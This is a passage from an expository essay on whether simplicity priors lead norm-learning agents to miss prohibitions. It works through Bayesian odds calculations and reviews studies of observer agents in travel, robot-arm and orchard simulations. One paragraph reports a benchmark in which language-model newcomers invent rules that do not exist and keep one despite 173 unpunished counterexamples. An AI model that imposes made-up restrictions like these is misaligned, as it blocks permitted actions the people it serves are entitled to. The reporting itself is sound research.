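# Simplicity priors in norm learning: do they miss prohibitions, and is that error safe?

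## Prohibitions, simple hypotheses and the two kinds of error

Norm learning means working out a community's rules from evidence of what its members do, say and object to. Children and people who move abroad do this, and researchers have written programs that attempt it. The evidence nearly always fits many sets of rules, so a learner needs some way to rank them before seeing any evidence. The usual ranking puts simple hypotheses first.

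A learner that favours simple hypotheses may overlook rules that exist, especially prohibitions, because "there is no rule here" is about as simple as a hypothesis can be. This is a conjecture. The preference for simplicity might do no harm once the learner has enough examples, or it might cause the opposite error, in which the learner sees prohibitions that don't exist. The outcome depends largely on what the learner observes and on what "simple" means.

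### Norms and their types

Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a specific context, provided that enough members of a given community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* illustrates the demand condition with coffee. Taking milk is common, but nobody insists that other people take it too, which makes it only a shared preference. Standing in line to order the coffee is a norm. The definition does not require punishment, since a community might have a norm that it has never needed to enforce.

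A prohibition is a norm that forbids a kind of act, an obligation (psychologists often write "prescription") requires one, and a permission allows one. Permissions mostly serve as exceptions, since nobody needs a rule to allow what no rule forbids. For example, visitors must keep out of the storeroom, but staff may go in.

In logic, obligation, prohibition and permission can be defined in terms of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes the traditional scheme, which starts from a single operator, O, for "it is obligatory that". Something is impermissible when its negation is obligatory (O¬p), and permissible when its negation is not obligatory (¬O¬p). Everything falls into exactly one of three classes: obligatory, impermissible or optional. The scheme assumes that obligations never conflict, though in real communities they may. A ban on smoking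 is an obligation not to smoke, so nothing in the logic makes prohibitions harder to learn than obligations, and any extra difficulty comes from the evidence.

### What compliance looks like

When everyone obeys a prohibition, an observer sees the same thing as when nobody happens to do the prohibited act. Suppose a newcomer spends an afternoon in a library reading room and sees nobody eating. The library may forbid food, but it may also be that everyone has had lunch, that there is a café downstairs, or that nobody has thought of eating there. The newcomer can't tell these apart by watching. By contrast, in a cafeteria where diners must return their trays, each diner who carries a tray to the rack adds a little evidence for the obligation.

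*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* describes the same gap and lists four sources from which people learn norms: explicit instruction, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and approval or disapproval. Most of these provide little evidence of prohibitions. Signs are rare, and spoken instructions may be rarer still. Consequences help when someone does a rare thing that visibly hurts another person, such as taking a stranger's ice cream. Disapproval is the clearest evidence, since anyone who sees a queue-jumper scolded learns the rule at once, but it requires a violation. People are hardly ever praised for abstaining. The paper notes that this is a problem for machines that learn from sanctions, because people express less disapproval in a society with high compliance, which is the kind of society where we would want an artificial agent to learn.

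Still, the absence of a behavior can be evidence of a rule against it, depending on how often people would do it if they were free to. One quiet afternoon in the reading room without anyone eating a sandwich is weak evidence of a rule against eating, but a month of lunch hours without one, in a room full of students, is much stronger. Nobody plays the trombone there either, but few people would even if it were allowed, so its absence is poor evidence of a rule.

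People also seem to represent the prohibitions they already know differently from obligations. Malle and colleagues showed participants pictures of everyday places, such as a library, a beach and a boardroom, and asked what one is supposed to do, allowed to do, or not allowed to do there. People listed an average of 4.95 prohibitions and 6.37 obligations. They also agreed less about prohibitions. On average, 27% of participants named each of a scene's ten most common prohibitions, while 37% named each of its ten most common obligations. In a further experiment, participants saw candidate acts one at a time. They took about 1.5 seconds to confirm that an act typical of the scene's prohibitions was forbidden, and about 1.1 seconds to confirm that an obligatory act was something they were supposed to do.

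The researchers' explanation is that a place brings to mind what to do in it, whereas a prohibition comes to mind only when someone considers the forbidden act. Some beaches need a rule about nudity, but no beach needs to state a rule against murder. The experiments used eight ordinary public scenes, and dangerous places may well bring more prohibitions to mind. They also tested recall and recognition of known norms, not the learning of new ones. But they suggest that a designer who tries to get round the observation problem by asking people for their rules will collect a shorter and patchier list of prohibitions than of obligations.

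### Weighing a rule against no rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much a weak piece of evidence should count. In the form that Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, use, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its prior (how probable it was before any data) times its likelihood (how probable the data would be if it were true). To compare two hypotheses, divide one such product by the other. The constant of proportionality cancels, which leaves the odds form:

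P(norm | data) / P(no norm | data) = [P(norm) / P(no norm)] × [P(data | norm) / P(data | no norm)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds. The second, the likelihood ratio, measures how much better the norm predicts the data than the no-norm hypothesis, which holds that no rule restricts the behaviour. If visitors to the reading room seldom eat anyway, both hypotheses predict a food-free afternoon almost equally well. The likelihood ratio is then barely above one, and the odds stay close to the prior odds. So a learner's starting assumptions affect its conclusions about prohibitions more than its conclusions about tray-returning, where each diner's behaviour changes the odds.

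A parsimony prior is a starting assumption that gives simpler hypotheses higher probability. At least three different things go by that description.

One measure of simplicity is description length. Using a fixed code, the learner adds the bits needed to write down the hypothesis, L(h), to the bits needed to write down the data with the help of the hypothesis, L(d | h), and picks the hypothesis with the smallest total. This is equivalent to a Bayesian prior of 2^(−L(h)), so every extra bit in the statement of a rule halves its prior probability. An empty list of rules takes almost no bits to write. The learner adds a prohibition only if it shortens the record of observations by more bits than it takes to state. A prohibition can shorten the record because an observer who is sure that nobody will eat needs no code word for eating and can use slightly shorter ones for everything else, but the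 saving per observation is small.

A probabilistic grammar gives a similar result. Goodman and colleagues generate rules the way a grammar generates sentences. In a toy grammar, the symbol A may turn into "Aa" or into "b", which yields the strings b, ba, baa and so on. If each choice has probability 1/2, then b has probability 1/2, ba has 1/4 and baa has 1/8. Likewise, the prior probability of a logical rule built from features falls roughly exponentially with the number of symbols, and a rule made by combining two others is less probable than either of them. The model concerns concepts in general, such as "large and red", but "no eating, in the reading room, unless you are staff" has the same kind of structure. The penalty on length also has some support in psychology. Goodman and colleagues cite earlier work by Jacob Feldman, one of the paper's authors, which found that the number of feature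 symbols in a concept predicts how hard people find it to remember.

A learner can also prefer fewer norms, whatever their length. Suppose there are N candidate norms and each holds independently with probability p. A particular set of k norms then has prior probability p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k), and each additional norm multiplies the prior by p/(1 − p). If p is 0.1, each added norm makes the set nine times less probable. Under this prior, a prohibition with no exceptions lowers the probability as much as one with five, as long as each counts as one norm. Merging several narrow norms into one broad norm raises it.

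All three rank the no-norm hypothesis first, though the rule-counting version does so only if p is below one half. That ranking need not be a flaw. If a community has no rule about most of the things its members could do, "no rule" is the right guess about an arbitrary act. Similarly, people prefer simpler explanations from childhood on, and Brooke-Wilson, Rosenfeld and colleagues argue in *Simplicity and Probability in Human Judgment* that at least one form of this preference follows from probability alone. A reasonable prior can still lead to mistakes when the evidence needed to correct it never arrives, which is often the case for prohibitions.

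### The size principle

Parsimony acts through the prior. The likelihood can exert a pressure the other way, which psychologists call the size principle: among hypotheses that fit the data, the one that allows fewer outcomes gains more support from each example. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, write it as

P(D | h) = [1 / size(h)]^n

where size(h) is the number or share of outcomes that the hypothesis allows and n is the number of examples. A hypothesis that allows many outcomes spreads its probability thinly over them, so it gives less to the ones that turn up.

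The effect can be very large. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* works through a case in which a helpful teacher picks two animals, dog and wolf, from a list of animals that produce a certain substance. The chance of drawing that pair is 1/36 × 1/35 if the list contains only the 36 species of canine, and 1/5,000 × 1/4,999 if it contains all mammals, assumed to number 5,000 species. After two examples, the evidence favours "canines" by about 19,837 to 1. This holds only because the teacher drew the examples from the list. If someone had chosen a dog and a wolf for unrelated reasons and then tested them, both hypotheses would have predicted the positive results equally well, so the size of the category would not have mattered.

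Small hypotheses often take longer to state, and when they do, the size principle conflicts with parsimony. *Learning multiple rules simultaneously* describes a model by Frank and Tenenbaum of infants who hear three-syllable strings that all begin with a repeated syllable and end in "di". With S syllables to choose from, S² strings end in "di", S² strings begin with a repetition, and only S strings do both. A parsimony prior favours either simple rule over the combination, but the size principle favours the combination by a factor of S for every example heard. With ten syllables, that factor is ten per example, while the prior penalises the longer rule only once, so a few examples outweigh the penalty.

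The effect on norm learning depends on what the examples are. When they are ordinary behaviour, and people choose at random among m possible acts, a prohibition on one act leaves m − 1, so every observation of another act favours the prohibition by a factor of m/(m − 1). The size principle then counts against the no-norm hypothesis, though slowly if m is large. The same happens when no norm exists and the missing act is merely unpopular, because the calculation assumes that people would otherwise do all m acts equally often. Where that assumption is false, a learner that makes it keeps counting ordinary behaviour as evidence for prohibitions that nobody holds.

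When a learner sees labelled violations, the size principle favours narrower prohibitions. Partington and colleagues describe an island with two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, where the learner sees four members of one group wearing ribbons and hears each time that this is against the rule. The learner must then work out whether the rule binds only that group or everyone. If the group makes up 20% of the islanders, the four examples favour the group-only rule by (1/0.2)^4, or 625 to 1. If it makes up 80%, they favour it by only about 2.4 to 1. Partington and colleagues, citing earlier work by Xu and Tenenbaum, point out that if every logically possible hypothesis had the same prior, the winner would be the one that covers only the examples seen. A learner therefore needs a prior that leans towards wider rules in order to generalise at all. Parsimony can supply one, since a general rule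 is usually shorter than a list of cases.

### Whether a rule exists, and how wide it is

So a preference for simplicity can push norm learning in opposite directions. It favors the hypothesis that no rule exists, but when applied to a rule's scope (the acts, people and situations it covers), it favors a rule without exceptions.

Suppose the library's real rule is that nobody may eat or drink in the reading room, except water from a closed bottle. A newcomer with a strong simplicity prior sees no one eating and concludes that there is no rule. Then a librarian scolds somebody for eating a sandwich. That rules out "no rule", so the newcomer moves to the next simplest hypothesis, a flat ban on food and drink, which also forbids the water. The same prior has made the newcomer first too lax and then too strict.

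A missed prohibition is a real prohibition that the learner fails to infer, and an invented prohibition is one that the learner infers although it doesn't exist. Errors of scope are partial versions of these. A ban that is too wide forbids some acts that the community allows, and a ban that is too narrow allows some that the community forbids.

More examples can correct an overly broad ban if they show people doing what it wrongly forbids. Goodman and colleagues let their learner treat any example as an outlier, but the likelihood falls exponentially with the number of examples that a rule gets wrong. The learner may therefore treat one reader who drinks from a bottle in front of the librarian as an outlier rather than add a clause to the rule, while ten such readers would justify the extra clause. The learner has to see these readers, though, because if it obeys its own flat ban, it will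 never discover the exception by drinking.

The phrase "no rule" also involves a hidden assumption about what is allowed by default. Any list of rules leaves most acts unmentioned, so a learner needs a closure rule, which is a default for those acts. Natural liberty is the closure rule that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, and residual prohibition is the closure rule that whatever is not permitted is forbidden. Both may look trivial, because "not forbidden" and "permitted" mean the same thing in the traditional logical scheme, but closure rules concern the rules on the learner's list, which may be incomplete. An empty list is equally short under either default, but it allows everything under natural liberty and nothing under residual prohibition. Simplicity therefore doesn't make a learner permissive by itself, but it does when combined with natural liberty. Most discussions of "no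 rule" take natural liberty for granted, though whether people apply it is a question for experiments.

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* sketches a robot with the opposite default. The robot plans mainly from its obligations in the current context and asks for clarification when a goal is not among them. This is partly for computational reasons, since checking every possible course of action against every prohibition could quickly become unmanageable.

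### Two ways of scoring a learner

Researchers commonly grade a learner by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the items it picked out that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that it picked out. The items can be either norms or acts, and the same terms describe opposite failings depending on which are counted.

When precision and recall are scored over norms, precision is the share of inferred norms that are real, so low precision means the learner invented norms. Recall is the share of real norms that the learner inferred, so low recall means it missed some. When they are scored over behaviour, precision is the share of the acts the learner considers allowed that the community really allows, so low precision means the learner's own acts break real norms. Recall is the share of allowed acts that the learner is willing to perform, so low recall means it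 avoids acts that are allowed.

Suppose there are ten possible acts in a library's reading room, and the library forbids two of them, eating and phone calls. A permissive learner infers no prohibitions, while a strict learner infers five, the two real ones and three false ones against whispering, laptops and bottled water.

| Score | Permissive learner | Strict learner |
|---|---|---|
| Precision over norms | undefined, as it inferred none | 2 of 5, or 40% |
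| Recall over norms | 0 of 2, or 0% | 2 of 2, or 100% |
| Precision over behaviour | 8 of 10, or 80% | 5 of 5, or 100% |
| Recall over behaviour | 8 of 8, or 100% | 5 of 8, or 62.5% |

The strict learner's precision is only 40% over norms but perfect over behaviour, so it breaks no rules. The permissive learner scores 80% despite having learned nothing, and it would score higher if acts were weighted by how often people do them, because forbidden acts tend to be rare. None of these figures reflects how serious an error is, since a phone call in a reading room and an hour without a laptop each count as one act.

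The comparison is harder when a learner infers a prohibition with the wrong scope. If the real rule is "no hot food" and the learner infers "no food", exact-match scoring counts one invented norm and one missed norm, with no credit for being partly right. Under behavioural scoring, the same learner breaks no rule and only avoids cold food unnecessarily.

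## A Bayesian observer that starts from "no norm"

*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that enters a society of other programs and works out the society's obligations and prohibitions by watching them. For each candidate norm, the program tracks the odds that the norm holds, relative to the hypothesis that the society has no norms. It is therefore a fairly direct test of whether starting from "no norm" makes a learner miss rules.

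The society is a random network of 35 places. Its members travel from a starting place to a destination, and norms restrict their routes. A norm can require or forbid a visit to some place at any point in the trip, at the next step after the traveller reaches a trigger place, or at any time after the trigger. Every kind of obligation has a matching prohibition, so the language has no built-in bias towards either.

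The observer uses odds because the candidate norms overlap. If a traveller can get from A to D only through B or C, a ban on going from A to B has the same effect as a requirement to go from A to C. More than one such hypothesis can be true, so the observer can't give them probabilities that sum to 1. It can still compare each one with "no norm", because that needs only two likelihoods. It considers one norm at a time, although seven hold at once in the experiments.

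### Evidence from routes and from sanctions

A route is evidence because of the other routes that the traveller could have taken. The observer knows the traveller's goal and all the plans that would achieve it. It assumes that a traveller who respects norms discards the plans that break them and picks at random from the rest, while other travellers pick at random from all the plans. So

P(route | norm) = k × (route's share of compliant plans) + (1 − k) × (route's share of all plans)

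where k is the proportion of travellers who respect norms.

Suppose two routes lead to the destination, one over a bridge and one through a tunnel, and the candidate norm forbids the bridge. With k at 0.99, the tunnel has a probability of 0.995 under the norm and 0.5 under "no norm", so one trip through the tunnel nearly doubles the odds of the norm against "no norm". One trip over the bridge divides those odds by 100. If only one of ten routes uses the bridge, each trip that avoids it multiplies the odds by 1.11.

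Sanctions supply separate evidence. The observer can recognise a sanction but can't tell which norm it enforces, or whether somebody is punishing the traveller for private reasons. In the experiments, the chance of private punishment is 1% per step, the chance that someone notices a violation is 99%, and the chance that a noticed violation is punished is also 99%. If a traveller is sanctioned on reaching the bridge, the odds of a norm against the bridge rise by a factor of 98, because the sanction has a probability of 0.98 under that norm and 0.01 under "no norm". A trip over the bridge without a sanction divides the odds by about 50. When a traveller takes the tunnel and isn't sanctioned, only the choice of route is evidence, because the lack of a sanction is equally likely under both hypotheses.

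The two kinds of evidence can cancel out. When only 1% of travellers ignore norms, a trip over a forbidden bridge is so surprising that it divides the odds that a norm exists by 100, and the sanction that follows only restores them. When 30% ignore norms, the same punished trip multiplies the odds by about 29. This fits the experiments, in which sanctions made more difference as violations became more common.

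People also revise their beliefs about whether a norm exists in both directions. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, told American adults about someone walking down a street with a piece of crumpled paper. Participants thought a norm against littering was more likely if the walker held on to the paper and less likely if the walker dropped it. If a bystander then asked the walker to pick it up, they thought the norm more likely again. However, the story made the opportunity to litter obvious, and most acts that people refrain from come with no such cue.

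Language models seem to learn much less from compliance. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed model-driven newcomers in simulated cafés and similar settings, each with one hidden and arbitrary norm, such as a ban on leaving by the left door. A red X marked every violation. The newcomers' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other people's, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. The best model, Claude Opus 5, finished its tasks without a violation in 55.3% of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0%, but 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm.

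These models did not default to "no norm" either. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it must keep its distance from members of other groups, and it kept that belief while others made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without a penalty. In Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% of the rules were not part of the real norm and did not follow from it. Asking the models for a belief about the norm may itself encourage them to come up with rules.

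### Obeying the likeliest norms

Cranefield and colleagues set the prior odds of every norm at 0.5, so "no norm" starts out twice as probable as any single candidate. This mild parsimony prior made no difference to what their agent did, because the agent ranks the norms by their odds and obeys a fixed number from the top of the list, even if some are less probable than "no norm". They call this conservative because the agent may avoid acts that are permitted. They also mention obeying only norms that are more probable than "no norm", in which case the prior would affect how many norms the agent obeys.

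In the main comparison, the agent nearly always adopted 18 norms. There were only seven real norms, so at least 11 of the 18 were surplus, and precision over norms could not have exceeded 39%. But some of the surplus norms may have been harmless, since one norm can include another. The researchers therefore measured precision and recall over behaviour, by comparing the trips the agent would make with those that comply with the real norms.

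The table gives the results after 20 observations, with 1% of behaviour ignoring the norms. It includes two earlier methods that the researchers tested on the same task.

| Method | Norms inferred | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian observer | 18.00 | 64.76 | 95.54 |
| Data mining | 7.95 | 45.00 | 5.22 |
| Plan recognition | 27.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The Bayesian agent broke a real norm on about a third of its trips and avoided fewer than 5% of the trips it could have made. So its behaviour was too lax, even though it obeyed more than twice as many norms as the society had. Presumably many of the surplus norms restricted little, and some of the real ones had not reached the top 18.

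More observations helped the agent drop restrictions that didn't exist, but did little to help it find the ones that did. After a single observation, precision was 62.63% and recall 43.16%. The next 19 observations raised recall by more than 50 points but precision by only about two, well within the variation between runs. More violations mainly hurt recall. When 30% of behaviour ignored the norms, precision was 67.36% and recall 85.14%.

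### Rivals that ruled out too much

The two earlier methods failed in the other direction. The data-mining method, by Savarimuthu and colleagues, looks for patterns in the events that precede sanctions. Its precision of 45% has a standard deviation of 49.74, as happens when each run scores either 100 or 0. So in a little under half the runs, the agent would make only a few trips, all of them compliant. In the other runs, it found no compliant trips.

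The plan-recognition method comes from *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2013. The program observes someone carrying out a plan, infers the goal, and generates every other plan that would have achieved it. Anything that appears only in the alternatives becomes a possible prohibition, and anything in the observed plan becomes a possible obligation. Later observations remove candidates. For example, if people reach the same destination by another route, the places they pass through can't be forbidden.

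A second version of the program tolerates violations by counting the evidence for and against each norm. It requires at least one supporting observation to infer an obligation, but none to infer a prohibition, as long as nobody has done the act. The program therefore assumes that any act it has never seen is forbidden, which is close to the closure rule of residual prohibition. Oren and Meneguzzi also report that, with few observations, their approach inferred many obligations that did not exist.

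In the 2016 comparison, this method inferred 30 norms from the first observation. From the fifth observation on, it scored zero on both measures because it rejected every plan that complied with the real norms. The agent may have had no acceptable plan left, so the zero for precision doesn't show that it broke rules. Cranefield and colleagues add that the test used norms written in their own language, which may have disadvantaged the other methods.

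Both the Bayesian observer and the plan-recognition program learn from what people avoid, but only the Bayesian observer adjusts for how surprising the avoidance is. If someone had ten routes and took one, their choice is very weak evidence against each of the other nine.

### A grammar that puts "no norm" first

The 2016 observer needs a complete list of candidate norms in advance. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a probabilistic grammar that can generate infinitely many norms. Each expression in the grammar is "no norm", an obligation, or a prohibition, and an obligation or prohibition can be combined with a permission that makes an exception to it.

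The grammar gives "no norm" a prior probability of 0.5 and divides the rest among all the other expressions. It favours short conditions over long ones and general terms over specific ones, so a norm about blocks of any colour is more probable than one about red blocks. This parsimony prior is much stronger than the one in 2016. It can be useful when a clause is redundant. For example, if an obligation covers only blue blocks, adding a clause that permits the agent to put green triangles in zone 1 doesn't change the predicted behaviour, so the higher prior makes the shorter expression more probable.

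Since the observer can't score infinitely many norms, it uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk designed to visit each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. The walk starts from an expression generated by the grammar. At each step, the observer picks a random part of the current expression and generates a replacement. It then accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on the prior and on how well each version fits the observations. It sometimes accepts a worse version, which helps the walk escape dead ends.

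Cranefield and Dhiman also reduced the weight of expressions that explain the observations no better than "no norm". Taken literally, this rule would apply to "no norm" itself, so the search may have visited it less often than a prior of 0.5 would suggest.

In the main test, a robot arm clears blocks from part of a table. The blocks differ in colour and shape, and the robot may put each one in any of three zones unless a norm restricts it. Under "no norm", each zone has probability 1/3. Under a norm that leaves two zones open, each of those has probability 1/2. The observer also accounts for the known proportion of runs in which the robot ignores norms and chooses freely.

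The researchers used a single true norm, which requires the robot to put the next block in zone 2 after putting a red block in zone 1, but always permits it to put square blocks in zone 3. They ran three trials at each of twelve levels of non-normative behaviour and scored the norm that the search visited most often.

| Executions that ignore the norm | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.920 | 0.974 |
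| 5% | 0.896 | 0.974 |
| 10% | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| 15% | 0.919 | 0.941 |
| 20% | 0.976 | 0.977 |
| 25% | 0.839 | 0.939 |
| 30% | 0.898 | 0.974 |
| 35% | 0.773 | 0.878 |
| 40% | 0.894 | 0.909 |
| 45% | 0.815 | 0.938 |
| 50% | 0.881 | 0.924 |
| 55% | 0.816 | 0.938 |

Precision never exceeds recall, so an agent that followed the inferred norm would break the true norm more often than it would avoid something permitted. The error is again on the permissive side. Cranefield and Dhiman's method also erred this way on the 2016 travel task, with 67.83% precision and 89.92% recall at 1% non-normative behaviour. The Bayesian learner in Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) tends to infer too many prohibitions, so the permissive error isn't a property of Bayesian learners in general.

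The scores are of limited use because the true norm applies only after a red block has gone into zone 1, so a robot acting at random would often comply. If one of the five blocks is red, fewer than 18% of random executions break the norm, and an observer that inferred nothing would have a precision above 0.82. Several figures in the lower half of the table are close to that baseline. Because the true norm consists of an obligation and a permission, the test shows that the observer can miss a norm but doesn't show whether prohibitions are easier to miss.

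Cranefield and Dhiman also calculated the posterior probability of the true norm and compared it with that of the best expression the search found. When at least 25% of behaviour was non-normative, another expression sometimes had a higher posterior probability than the true norm, and it was always "no norm". In these trials the observer would have preferred "no norm" even if the search had found the true norm. In some other trials with many violations, the search never found the true norm or an equivalent. The random walks also showed signs of not having settled, so some of the errors in the table may come from too short a search.

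### How many compliant moves outweigh the prior

A small calculation shows how the prior, the type of norm and the rate of violations combine. Suppose a robot chooses among three equally likely zones, and the observer starts with odds of 500 to 1 in favour of "no norm", as it would if "no norm" had a prior of 0.5 and the norm in question had a prior of 0.001.

Each compliant move has probability 1/2 under a prohibition on one zone and 1/3 under "no norm", so it multiplies the odds of the prohibition by 1.5. The observer reaches even odds when 1.5^n is at least 500, which takes 16 moves. An obligation to use one zone gives that zone a probability of 1, so each compliant move multiplies the odds of the obligation by 3, and six moves are enough.

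The observer learns the obligation faster because it rules out two zones, while the prohibition rules out only one. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, point out a similar asymmetry for the agent, since an obligation specifies what to do while a prohibition only removes an option. With only two zones, the difference would disappear because forbidding one would amount to requiring the other.

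If 25% of moves ignore the norm and the observer knows this, then under the prohibition a third of those moves, or one move in 12 overall, land in the forbidden zone. Each of the other 11 multiplies the odds of the prohibition by 1.375, and the one violation divides them by 4. Twelve typical moves multiply the odds by about 8.3, so the observer needs about 36 moves to overcome the prior. If 50% of moves ignore the norm, it needs about 89.

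| Moves that ignore the norm | Prohibition on one zone | Obligation to use one zone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 6 |
| 25% | about 36 | about 12 |
| 50% | about 89 | about 27 |

In all these cases the prior only delays the right answer, and even a strong prior doesn't delay it much, because the evidence multiplies from move to move. If the prior odds for "no norm" were a million to 1, the observer would need 35 compliant moves instead of 16 to infer the prohibition.

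A wrong estimate of the violation rate can do more damage. Suppose the observer expects 1% of moves to ignore the norm when the real figure is 25%. Each violation divides the odds of the prohibition by 100, while each compliant move multiplies them by about 1.5. On average the odds fall slightly with each move, so the observer grows more confident in "no norm" the longer it watches. Cranefield and Dhiman avoid this problem by assuming that the observer knows the rate or has estimated it accurately.

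### Acts that people seldom do anyway

The three-zone example makes most prohibitions look easier to learn than they are, because without the norm the robot would use the forbidden zone a third of the time. Suppose people would choose the forbidden act only 1% of the time if it were allowed. The probability of a compliant move is then 0.99 under "no norm" and 1 under the prohibition. Each compliant move multiplies the odds in favor of the prohibition by 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so the observer needs about 619 of them to reach even odds. For an act that people would choose 0.1% of the time, it needs about 6,200.

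An obligation to do something people would rarely choose to do is much easier to detect. If people would do it 1% of the time when free to choose, and everyone now does it, each observation multiplies the odds of an obligation by 100, so two observations overcome the same prior.

For rare acts, the number of observations needed is roughly the natural logarithm of the prior odds against a norm, divided by the act's frequency. An act that is ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as many observations, while raising the prior odds from 500:1 to 5,000:1 adds only about a third.

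Researchers have done a similar calculation for language learning, using real frequencies. English speakers can say "I'm gonna leave" but not "I'm gonna the store", and children learn this although adults seldom correct them. *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2010) describes how to estimate how long a learner guided by description length would need to learn such a restriction. The number of occurrences needed is the number of bits needed to encode the restriction divided by the number of bits it saves per occurrence. Dividing that result by the number of occurrences per year gives the time in years.

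Across 17 constructions, the estimates ranged from a few years to longer than a human life. Hsu and colleagues treat them as a guide to which restrictions are harder to learn, not as literal ages, because they depend on assumptions about the child's existing grammar. The range still illustrates how the same preference for simplicity can delay learning some restrictions, which the learner would pick up in childhood, and prevent it from learning others within a lifetime.

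### When parsimony delays detection and when it prevents it

Some simplicity-based learners would never infer a prohibition from compliant behaviour, however common the act. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of programs that infer rules in temporal logic, describes the standard case. A program that sees only acceptable behaviour and looks for the smallest formula that fits it will return "true", which every possible sequence of events satisfies, no matter how many examples it sees. One remedy, by Roy and colleagues, is to set a maximum size and choose a fitting formula such that no other fitting formula within that limit is stricter.

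A Bayesian observer doesn't have this problem as long as compliant behaviour is at least slightly more probable under the norm. The penalty for complexity stays the same while the evidence accumulates, so the prior only delays detection. In practice, though, an observer who sees too few relevant choices will never detect the norm. Someone who watches one such choice a day would need about 20 months to detect a prohibition on the 1% act, and 17 years for the 0.1% act. A weaker prior would shorten the wait, but even with the prior odds of 2 to 1 that Cranefield and colleagues used, detecting a prohibition on the 0.1% act would take nearly two years.

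All of these figures assume that the observer knows how often people would do the act without the norm. In the travel and robot experiments, the observer can work this out because it is given the full set of plans or zones. A newcomer often lacks this knowledge, and then can't tell a forbidden act from an unpopular one. Seeing more compliant behaviour doesn't help, so the newcomer keeps its initial belief.

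This may have affected the one study that applied the method to real societies. In *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020) analysed 513,906 sequences of events between pairs of governments, taken from a year of news reports. They found 173 norms that were more probable than "no norm": 157 obligations and only 16 prohibitions. A parsimony prior can't explain the imbalance, because Murali and colleagues set the prior odds of every norm at one and their language allowed as many prohibitions as obligations.

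They had no list of plans to show what governments would do without norms, so they estimated this from the same news reports. If a prohibition already keeps some kind of event rare, the event is also rare in that estimate, and adding the prohibition explains little more. That could account for part of the gap, though nobody has a true list of international norms to check against. Some of the obligations may just be habits. Governments fulfilled the top-ranked one, a duty to consult the other country, only 22.5% of the time, and seldom faced sanctions when they didn't.

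If other people respond to violations, those violations can settle whether a prohibition exists when compliance alone cannot. With the sanction probabilities from the 2016 experiments, and if the norm is ignored in 25% of moves, each punished violation multiplies the odds of the prohibition by about 25, so two are enough to overcome prior odds of 500 to 1 against it. For the 1% act, however, a violation would occur only about once in 400 moves.

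## A Bayesian learner that infers too many norms

Cranefield and colleagues' observers tended to be too permissive, but a closely related learner infers too many norms. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) placed a newcomer in a simulated orchard whose members followed up to five norms. The newcomer started with a low prior probability for each candidate norm, yet when five norms were in force, it ended up with about two false norms for every real one.

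### The orchard

The orchard is a grid world built in Melting Pot, a DeepMind simulator for groups of interacting agents. An agent gains 1 point for each apple it eats and loses 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster when other apples surround them, and more slowly as a nearby river fills with dirt. The group therefore does badly if its members strip the trees or don't clean the river. Each agent has a marked territory, but nothing physically protects it. An agent's appearance shows whether it is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

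Three experienced agents, one in each role, are certain of the norms. The full version has five norms. Two are prohibitions that apply to everyone: don't empty the orchard, and don't take apples from someone else's territory. The other three are obligations that depend on the role. The cleaner must clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% dirty, the egalitarian must clean it too, and the farmer must pay the cleaner in apples.

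The newcomer joins them for 300 steps with a list of 68 candidate norms (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations). Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated the list by combining a few conditions and thresholds, so many candidates are close variants. Seven forbid all movement when the river is dirtier than a given level, from 30% to 60% in steps of five percentage points. Another 21 require one of the three roles to clean the river at one of those levels. Some are odd, such as a ban on moving while facing east.

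According to the appendix, every candidate norm starts with a probability of 0.05, and the newcomer obeys a norm once its probability reaches 0.95. The odds must therefore rise from 1:19 to 19:1, a factor of 361.

### Apples left on the tree

The learner assumes that all the other agents know the norms and plan accordingly. For each candidate norm, it calculates how much each possible act would be worth to such a planner, counting future rewards, the cost of acting and a penalty of 1 for breaking a prohibition. It then predicts behaviour with

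P(act | norm) ∝ exp(Q(act))

where Q is the calculated worth. Better acts are more probable, but no act is ruled out.

Suppose an agent can either take an apple from a neighbour's territory or step elsewhere. Ignoring later steps and the small cost of acting, taking the apple is worth 1 if no norm forbids it and 0 if one does, because the penalty cancels the reward. Stepping elsewhere is worth 0 either way. So the agent leaves the apple with probability 0.27 without the norm and 0.50 with it. Each apple left alone multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 1.86, and ten are enough to reach the threshold. Avoiding a forbidden step that offered no reward would multiply the odds by only 1.46, so the learner gets stronger evidence when others pass up something they want.

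Violations are weak evidence against a norm in this model. Seeing an agent take the apple multiplies the odds of the norm by 0.68, and seeing a single apple left alone more than offsets that. In the travel experiments of Cranefield and colleagues, one violation could divide the odds by 100. The orchard agents also never punish each other, so the learner can learn only from their ordinary behaviour.

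### Thirteen norms instead of five

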